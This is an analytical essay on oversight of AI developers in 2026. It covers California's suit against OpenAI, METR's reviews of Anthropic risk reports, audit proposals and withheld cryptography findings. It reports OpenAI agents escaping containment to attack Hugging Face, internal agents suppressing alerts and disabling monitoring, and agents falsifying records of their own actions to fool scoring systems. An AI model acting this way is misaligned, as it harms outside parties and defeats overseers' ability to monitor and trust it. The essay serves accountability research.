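| Whether OpenAI's inquiry and fixes were adequate | OpenAI is still obstructing the state's attempts to work out the right fixes |

The figure of 80 shows how much a demand backed by law can add to what the public knows. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two totals may not count the same things, since a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack lasting days. But if the state's account is right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, and the invited investigation could not have established this because the wider pattern was outside its scope.

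The subpoenas seem to have produced far fewer documents. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the company engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

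If Bonta's description is accurate, OpenAI gave three people with no legal power some 1,300 unredacted transcripts in less than three weeks, but nearly seven weeks after the September subpoena it had given the state's lawyers little beyond blog posts and redacted messages. The most likely explanation is that METR could not fine OpenAI and had given it a veto over what to publish. The state could use the evidence however it liked, including in a lawsuit, so OpenAI's lawyers had a strong reason to hand over as little as possible.

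The invited report may also have helped the state. Xinhua reports that California's filing says about 700 agents took part in the attack, the same number the METR and Redwood investigators had published in August. Boone notes that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably advise it to volunteer less next time. That would be bad for the public, but the alternative is to let a company avoid a lawsuit by admitting part of what happened.

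### What the lawsuit could bring out

Discovery gives California a second chance to get the documents, this time with a judge already overseeing the case. To prove that OpenAI's assurances were deceptive, the state has to compare them with what the company knew, so internal records are plainly relevant. Its lawyers could ask for monitoring alerts from the weeks before the attack, the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke, the messages in which managers decided to continue testing, and the full list of incidents. They could also question engineers under oath. Because the foundation is also a defendant, they could ask what its Safety and Security Committee knew and when.

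They could probably get material from METR and Redwood as well. A non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena, so the private reports, including their 100 or more quotations, could be obtained unless a judge decides otherwise. An outside reviewer can therefore promise a company only that it won't disclose confidential material voluntarily.

If OpenAI's lawyers directed part of the internal inquiry, the company can claim that the papers from that part are privileged. It can also ask the judge to dismiss the case before much discovery, and a settlement could end the case at any time.

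The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the value of the free credits the METR investigators used. California courts can also count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. Even so, the court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

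### The public-interest groups' complaint

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, brought a broader case in the same San Francisco court in November. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. The lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former New Jersey attorney general.

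The groups argue that all five developers keep building systems they know they cannot reliably control, and they seek an injunction rather than money. They list several incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the companies' leaders on the chance of catastrophe. Most of this evidence was already public, as one would expect, since the plaintiffs had no subpoena power before they sued.

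Discovery could be more valuable in this case than in California's, because it would reach companies that have disclosed very little. Soon after the attack, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported that their models had escaped containment, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not mean they had nothing to report. If a judge allowed the groups to ask each defendant for a list of such incidents, the answers would probably provide much of the missing information.

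The groups first have to show that they can sue. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by diverting staff and resources to respond to the practice, but the defendants will surely dispute that these groups meet it. Bonta doesn't have to show a loss. The groups' claim is also harder to prove than the state's, because they want a court to find that five companies' whole way of developing AI is unlawful, while Bonta has to show that one company's assurances were misleading or its testing unsafe.

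### What could stay hidden anyway

Neither lawsuit guarantees that the public will read the evidence. OpenAI will almost certainly ask for a protective order, and would likely want it to cover much of what it redacted from the METR report: how it trained the main model, the agents' raw reasoning, and the names of outside services the agents used. Details of weaknesses that OpenAI has not yet fixed should stay secret for a while in any case.

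In California, the presumption that court records are open does not extend to papers filed with discovery motions, so the public might not see parts of the dispute over what OpenAI must hand over. State law also generally forbids officials to reveal private business information obtained through an investigative subpoena, except in court and a few other settings. Bonta could therefore include the figure of 80 in a complaint, but he generally could not post OpenAI's files on his website.

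The public might therefore learn most from a trial and least from an early settlement, as in Musk's case against OpenAI. Bonta can reduce that risk by requiring a published account of the incidents in any settlement. A private plaintiff could ask for the same, but would find it easier to accept money instead.

### Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report

California already had a law for incidents with frontier models, SB 53, but it is unclear whether it covered this one. KQED concluded that it did not, because the law required OpenAI to report only incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

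The first reason applies to most of the definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. But the category for models that deceive their developers does not require injury.

KQED's second reason is weaker than it looks because the exclusion applies to an evaluation designed to provoke the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to make agents mislead OpenAI. Whether the attack was reportable therefore depends on what the agents were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents in their dataset showed clear interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent succeeded in small tests. In the reasoning the researchers read, however, the agents always wanted to fool the automated scoring system and never a human. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is different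 from evading its monitoring. The state could answer that an agent that falsifies a record for the scorer also falsifies it for anyone else who reads it.

The remaining condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, somewhat favors the state. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one way a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents had just carried out a small version of such an attack. Still, a court could reasonably decide either way. The law needs a better definition because it leaves this much doubt about an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

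A clear duty to report would have helped the state more than the public. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records requests, so even if OpenAI had filed one, the public might still have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bloomberg in July that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without saying what it told them.

Bonta could still add a claim under SB 53 if one of the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke was a commitment in its published safety framework. The maximum penalty per violation under SB 53 is 400 times that under the Unfair Competition Law.

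### How air-accident investigators get their evidence

Aviation has dealt with the same problem for much longer. After a crash, the airline and the manufacturer hold much of the evidence, understand it best, and stand to lose the most if it shows they were at fault. When the B-29 crashed in Georgia in 1948, the Air Force investigated itself and withheld the report. If the plane had been an airliner, a civilian agency would have investigated and published its findings.

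The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, now does that job. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. The board can investigate without an invitation. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and of certain serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. The board can subpoena records and witnesses, and it decides which questions to ask and how far back to look.

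The board depends on the companies for expertise and usually invites the manufacturer and the airline to take part as "parties", whose engineers help examine the wreckage and the data. This resembles METR's reliance on OpenAI's researchers and models, and creates a similar risk that the company will steer the inquiry. But a party cannot send lawyers or insurers, and the board can expel one that breaks its rules. Parties may comment on the evidence and propose findings, but the board writes the report.

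The board also handles secrets in a way that AI investigations could copy. If it wants to publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, it normally notifies the owner first and hears any objection, in a closed session if necessary, before making the decision itself. It cannot release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes a transcript of the parts it considers relevant. OpenAI's cap of thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning served some of the same purpose, but OpenAI set the number. Under the aviation rule, METR and Redwood would have decided which passages readers needed.

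Congress also addressed the fear that an honest report will be used against whoever cooperated. People who sue for damages after a crash cannot use the board's report as evidence, but they can use much of the factual material its investigators collected. This reduces the incentive to hide things from the board without protecting a negligent airline from liability. METR could not offer OpenAI this protection, and the state seems to have used a figure from METR's report in its complaint within three months.

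The comparison has limits. A plane crash is hard to miss, but OpenAI did not notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until it heard from the victim, and a duty to report does not help when the company has not detected the incident. Aircraft models also change slowly enough for an investigation of a year or more to be useful, while an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. METR's report came out six weeks after the attack, by which time the safety board would have published only a preliminary report. The board is also less secure than it was before President Trump dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

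A developer could adopt several of these rules by contract before its next incident. It could let the outside investigators choose the dates and the questions, give itself a week to object to publishing a secret, and leave the final decision to the investigators or an arbitrator. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to argue for each of its redactions instead of making them on its own. But no contract with OpenAI could have let METR question Hugging Face's engineers against their will or find out whether Google had an incident of its own.

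## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and review by outsiders with access

METR began its investigation at OpenAI after something had gone wrong. Its earlier work for Anthropic, which started in March 2026, was to check the company's reasons for thinking that a model already on sale was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's published argument did not adequately support it.

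### The claim about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It includes automated research because a model that could do scientists' work might speed up a field enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic pays most attention to AI research, since faster progress there could bring other dangers sooner.

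Anthropic rated this risk "very low", the lowest of its four ratings. In the report's summary, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from being able to fully automate research. In the detailed section, it claimed only that the model had not reached that point or come very close to it.

Anthropic could not base this claim on its usual tests, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of them. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

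### When the policy requires an outside reader

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It commits the company to a risk report every three to six months.

The redaction rules are looser than those in SB 53. Anthropic may redact a report to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and the policy also allows for other reasons. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly.

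The policy makes outside review compulsory only when a report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model**, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Roughly, either the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.
- **It is "significantly redacted"**, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge the conclusions.

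Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Since April 29, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

When a review is compulsory, the reviewer gets good terms. Anthropic must share the report within a week of giving it to the board, and may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. The reviewer assesses both the redactions and the report's argument, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic picks the reviewer with the trust's approval. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company.

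However, Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and again in July, and decides when a model has crossed it. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but something else slows it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This definition is defensible, but an outsider would need the company's internal figures to apply it.

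By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.6 was far from this threshold. The policy therefore did not require an outside review in February, but Anthropic arranged one.

### What METR read and what it found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the non-public material that Anthropic supplied. On March 6, Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic followed up with respondents. METR also used material from its earlier review of a separate report on sabotage, which it had read unredacted (METR, 2026).

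Employees had to say in the survey whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1 percent and someone who put it at 45 percent would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low.

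METR also thought the wording might have nudged people toward reassuring answers. The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubts that people can judge such things well. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent.

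Five of the 16 employees at first chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic concluded in the report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, however, it disclosed that one of the five, whom it had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question. METR described the results more accurately, saying that fifteen people put the chance below 50 percent, some of them only after the follow-up, and one person had not directly answered.

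One changed answer out of sixteen would not have made Opus 4.6 dangerous, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and readers of the public report could not have found the mistake. METR found the mistake because of what Anthropic told it. The reviewers saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so they could not check whether the other four respondents had changed their minds freely, although they had no reason to suspect strong pressure.

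METR's broadest objection is to Anthropic's reasoning, and it would apply even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. But AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the research direction.

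METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its rating in February. A model used only inside a company would have no such public record, so a reviewer would have to rely much more on the developer's own case.

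### What Anthropic agreed to correct

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the corrections METR expected. Anthropic planned to clarify that one respondent had never directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not make the survey more informative. METR kept its larger objections in both versions. For the next survey, it recommended a bigger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "less than 1 percent."

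METR noted that neither the report nor its review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic had given to selected organizations that month.

### How much a voluntary review can prove

Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review. It did neither, and METR published a finding that the company's argument was inadequate. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, people would eventually have asked where it was, because the company let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact reviews but not veto them.

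The episode is good evidence that a reviewer with access can find errors that the public can't, and that a company will sometimes tolerate having them published. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when the stakes are higher. METR's criticism caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but METR agreed that the model was safe enough in the relevant respect, so Anthropic didn't have to withdraw a product. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had a far stronger reason to use its veto.

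The review also cannot establish that METR saw everything important, because Anthropic chose the reviewer and most of the material. Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any redactions in the report, but the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had left out, and METR did not examine whether those omissions were appropriate. SB 53 leaves the same gap for omissions. The companies that agree to a review are also probably not the ones that most need it.

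### A verdict without most of its evidence

Anthropic returned to the subject in its next risk report, in August, when the evidence had become more valuable to competitors. It wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 using one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but, as METR pointed out, "roughly two" would have been more informative.

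According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR access again. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could still veto what they wrote. METR had much deeper access for its review of automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

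METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the restrictions that came with this deeper access. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gives readers more information than the redaction summary statement in the Hugging Face report did. Readers still have to trust METR about how the redacted evidence supports its conclusions, and METR admits that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

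Anthropic's commercial reason for withholding these facts is believable. But a citizen would need the same facts to judge whether AI progress is getting out of control, so no redaction can hide the trade secret without also hiding the evidence of danger.

On November 9 Anthropic wrote that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that Anthropic had met the threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

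Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. The difference matters because the policy requires outside review when a *model* crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could cross it as a company without having to undergo a review. The company may well not read its policy that way, but only Anthropic gets to interpret it.

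### Four companies and the right to leave quietly

METR had meanwhile tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the use of AI agents inside the four companies between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI.

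METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report without the facts they withheld. No company had a right to approve the public report, but each received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The lack of a veto over the report made this process meaningfully more independent than the Anthropic review.

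But any company could leave without explanation until it had approved its non-public facts for publication. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. They can't tell whether xAI, for example, declined, withdrew or was never invited. A company that stayed could remove or anonymize any non-public fact about itself, and METR noted only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

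METR's need for good relations with the companies affected this report too. METR sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. This was a sensible way to persuade four rivals to take part in an experiment, but it makes the report less useful to a customer or legislator who wants to know which of them is the most careless.

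### What a fuller audit would need

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose replacing one-off arrangements of this kind with regular audits, in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims. Several of them work at METR and other organizations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience with this kind of work.

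Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At the next level, auditors use more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

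METR's review of the February report probably belongs near the bottom of this scale. METR had internal documents but had not chosen them, and it relied on Anthropic's summaries of the conversations with employees. An auditor at a higher level would want the original survey responses and a chance to interview the five people who had changed or withheld their answers.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors access to the inside of the models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would read it under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

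The proposals on independence address problems that METR's reviews have. Standard terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the one Congress created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. A company could accept most of these terms by contract, but it cannot create a body with authority over its competitors' auditors.

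Developers resist giving auditors deep access partly because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether other resources can make up for limited access. They varied how far the auditor could see into a model, how many questions the auditor could ask it, and how much computing power the auditor had, measured by the size of the small neural network that did the auditing. For every combination, they trained auditing networks of several designs and kept the best score. They then looked for different combinations with equal scores, because in those cases an auditor could give up some of one resource in return for more of another.

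The answer depended on what the auditor was looking for:

| **Audit task** | **Models audited** | **What helped most** |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether a model treats two groups differently | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and more computing power |
| Detecting that a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing the model's internal calculations |
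| Detecting lies by a language model | Four large language models | A first look inside the model; further access added little |

So a developer that wants to protect its model's internals could reasonably let a fairness auditor ask more questions instead. That offer would be poor if the auditor suspected the developer of faking the answers, and an accountability audit has to deal with that suspicion. These results come from simulations, mostly on very small models, and they don't show how many documents an auditor of Anthropic's survey should read. But they weaken the case that a company must either give auditors full access or refuse.

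### Sealing a reason and fixing a release date

A company that won't let a reviewer publish its reasons can still make sure that it can't change them later. Suppose a developer releases a model two months early because it believes that a rival is about to release a similar one with weaker safeguards. It can't explain this without revealing how it knows. It could do the following on its own:

1. It writes a memo with the decision, the reason, the evidence, the names of the people who decided, and any dissent.
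2. It adds a long random string to the memo and runs both through a cryptographic hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint is 64 characters long.
3. It publishes the fingerprint on the day of the decision, somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper notice.
4. It deposits the memo and the random string with a third party, perhaps a law firm or a university archive, which computes the fingerprint again to check that it matches.
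5. It instructs the third party to publish both on a fixed date, say two years later, without asking for permission again.

In symbols, the company publishes the fingerprint c = H(r + m), where H is the hash function, r is the random string, m is the memo, and the plus sign joins the two end to end. Once m and r are public, anyone can compute H(r + m) and compare the result with c. Changing a single comma in the memo would produce a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint. The random string prevents a competitor from guessing the memo by computing the fingerprints of thousands of likely sentences and checking for a match.

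A match proves that the exact text existed by the day the fingerprint appeared. This is useful because organizations change their reasons. In *Reynolds*, the Air Force turned to military secrets only after its first argument had failed. A sealed memo from the day of its first refusal would have shown whether anyone was worried about secrets at the time.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a memo is true. If Anthropic had sealed its sentence about the survey in February, the fingerprint would have matched even though the sentence was wrong. Sealing the 16 original responses before contacting anyone would have been more useful, because a later reader could have counted them.

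| **What a reader may ask later** | **Whether the sealed memo answers it** |
|---|---|
| Did the company rewrite its reason afterwards? | Yes, by comparing fingerprints |
| Did it have this reason when it decided? | It had the text by then, but may not have believed it |
| Was the evidence accurate? | No |
| Did it leave out an inconvenient fact? | No |
| Did it seal a different reason too, and plan to reveal whichever looked better? | Only if the third party publishes every memo it holds about the decision |

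An outside reviewer could fill some of these gaps by reading the memo in confidence, checking what can be checked, and publishing an opinion that cites the fingerprint. Two years later, readers could see exactly which text the reviewer had endorsed. The reviewer would have a good incentive to read carefully, because approving a weak argument would embarrass both the reviewer and the company.

The delay is the obvious drawback. After two years the model may be obsolete and the executives gone, so the memo can't help anyone decide whether to use the model now. A company's lawyers would probably insist on bland wording, since a court could order the third party to hand the memo over early. The company could also pick a release date so distant that nobody would care by then. Officials can pick distant dates for government secrets too, but they must work within limits that the president has set.

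However, the scheme is cheap, and it doesn't destroy a trade secret before the release date, because the fingerprint reveals nothing and the third party is bound to confidentiality. If the company fingerprinted each section of the memo separately, it could keep a source's name sealed for longer and others could still verify the rest. It could also use two unrelated hash functions in case someone breaks one. If a large developer wrote the commitment into its safety framework, California could enforce it under SB 53.

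### Why rivals cannot simply agree to do the same

The memo about the rival would be more convincing if the rival had sealed its own plans at the time, because readers could eventually compare the memo with those plans. Developers might therefore want to set up a sealing scheme together. Some would like to go further and agree to delay dangerous models until an outside reviewer has approved them.

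American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

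A good motive is a weak defense in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favor of it. AI developers that agreed to hold back their models for safety would have to explain why their case was different.

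On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements alone are thin evidence of an agreement, because competitors may hold the same opinion and say so. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. But if a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could use discovery to look for private conversations behind the statements.

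The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree about. A common format for sealed memos would probably be safe, since each company would still decide what to release and when. Sharing the memos would be much more dangerous, because they would contain release plans, and competitors who know each other's plans can coordinate without a formal deal. The four-company pilot avoided some of this danger because METR wrote a separate private report for each company.

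Anthropic has tried to get some of the benefit of an agreement without making one. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it commits to delay developing and deploying its most capable models as needed to match their safety measures. It also commits to delay as needed if it is clearly in the lead and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained. A company can adopt such a policy alone, although a plaintiff might argue that it invites rivals to coordinate. The first condition is hard to verify because the evidence Anthropic would need about its competitors is mostly their trade secrets. An auditor that all the companies trusted could confirm that the condition holds without passing on the secrets.

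Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A favorable letter makes a government lawsuit unlikely, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Altman is right about anything a developer can do alone, including sealed memos and outside reviews. But companies would need Congress to protect them from private lawsuits if they made a binding agreement to slow down.

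## The December 2026 cryptography findings and company secrets that affect national security

On December 5, 2026, the rival developers Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they would not describe the weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a password unreadable on its way to a bank and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. The researchers made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

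The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". They also moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Replacing cryptography across a large company is expensive, so the earlier switch is modest evidence that they believe their own claims.

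### What outsiders could confirm

Three days earlier, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes) and two other US federal offices had written in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks that same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

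Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the firmest confirmation on December 3, before the companies had said anything publicly about these findings. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid, and related to algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

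This is much better evidence than a company's word, because the centre sells no AI models and would embarrass itself by vouching for a false claim. But the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't mention any test by the centre itself. The American agencies judged the threat in consultation with the companies, so all these reassurances may come from the same analysis. Whitehouse also spoke of a single discovery, while the companies say they each found weaknesses, so the public can't tell whether he was confirming one company's work or both.

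Everyone else has had to guess from clues, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose staff had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on today's web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers also use that word for attacks nobody can yet carry out.

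The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement that named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy. He worries that the resulting panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems.

### How this differs from a trade secret

The stated reason for this silence is that attackers, rather than competitors, could use the details against people who have never heard of either company. An official must give a similar reason to classify a document. This reason justifies withholding the attack even from people who would normally have a good claim to see it, because publishing a working attack before anyone can replace the algorithm harms the public, whatever the cryptographer's motives.

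Anthropic has published such work when the danger was smaller. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how outsiders can check such claims. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, is harder to check because it only reduces the work an attacker would need. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

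If the December findings are of the subtler kind, the companies cannot demonstrate them by breaking something in public. Even if they could, the demonstration would reveal which algorithm was weak.

The safety argument is stronger for some of the information the companies withheld than for the rest. Their methods probably include ways of training and directing models that would interest a competitor as much as a spy. The argument is most doubtful for the dates. They might help a foreign laboratory estimate how long it would need to catch up, but they would also show how long the companies waited before telling the government, and how long the government then waited before warning everyone else.

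### Claude Mythos Preview and the public evidence

Anthropic had asked for a similar kind of trust in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

The research group Epoch AI examined the claim in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, using only public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in discovering them. This difference matters because a criminal needs to do both, while a company repairing its software mainly needs to find the flaws.

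Epoch AI could determine whether the published results were out of line with those of earlier models, but it could not inspect flaws that Anthropic had kept private while others repaired them, or measure what an ordinary criminal could have done with the model. It therefore could not establish that the restriction was necessary. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The launch may mean that the April warning was exaggerated or that two months had been enough to build the safeguards, and the public evidence fits both explanations.

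The British centre could confirm a fact that Epoch AI had no way to check, but only Epoch AI showed its reasoning, so a reader who disagrees with Epoch AI can look for the mistake.

### Danger as advertising

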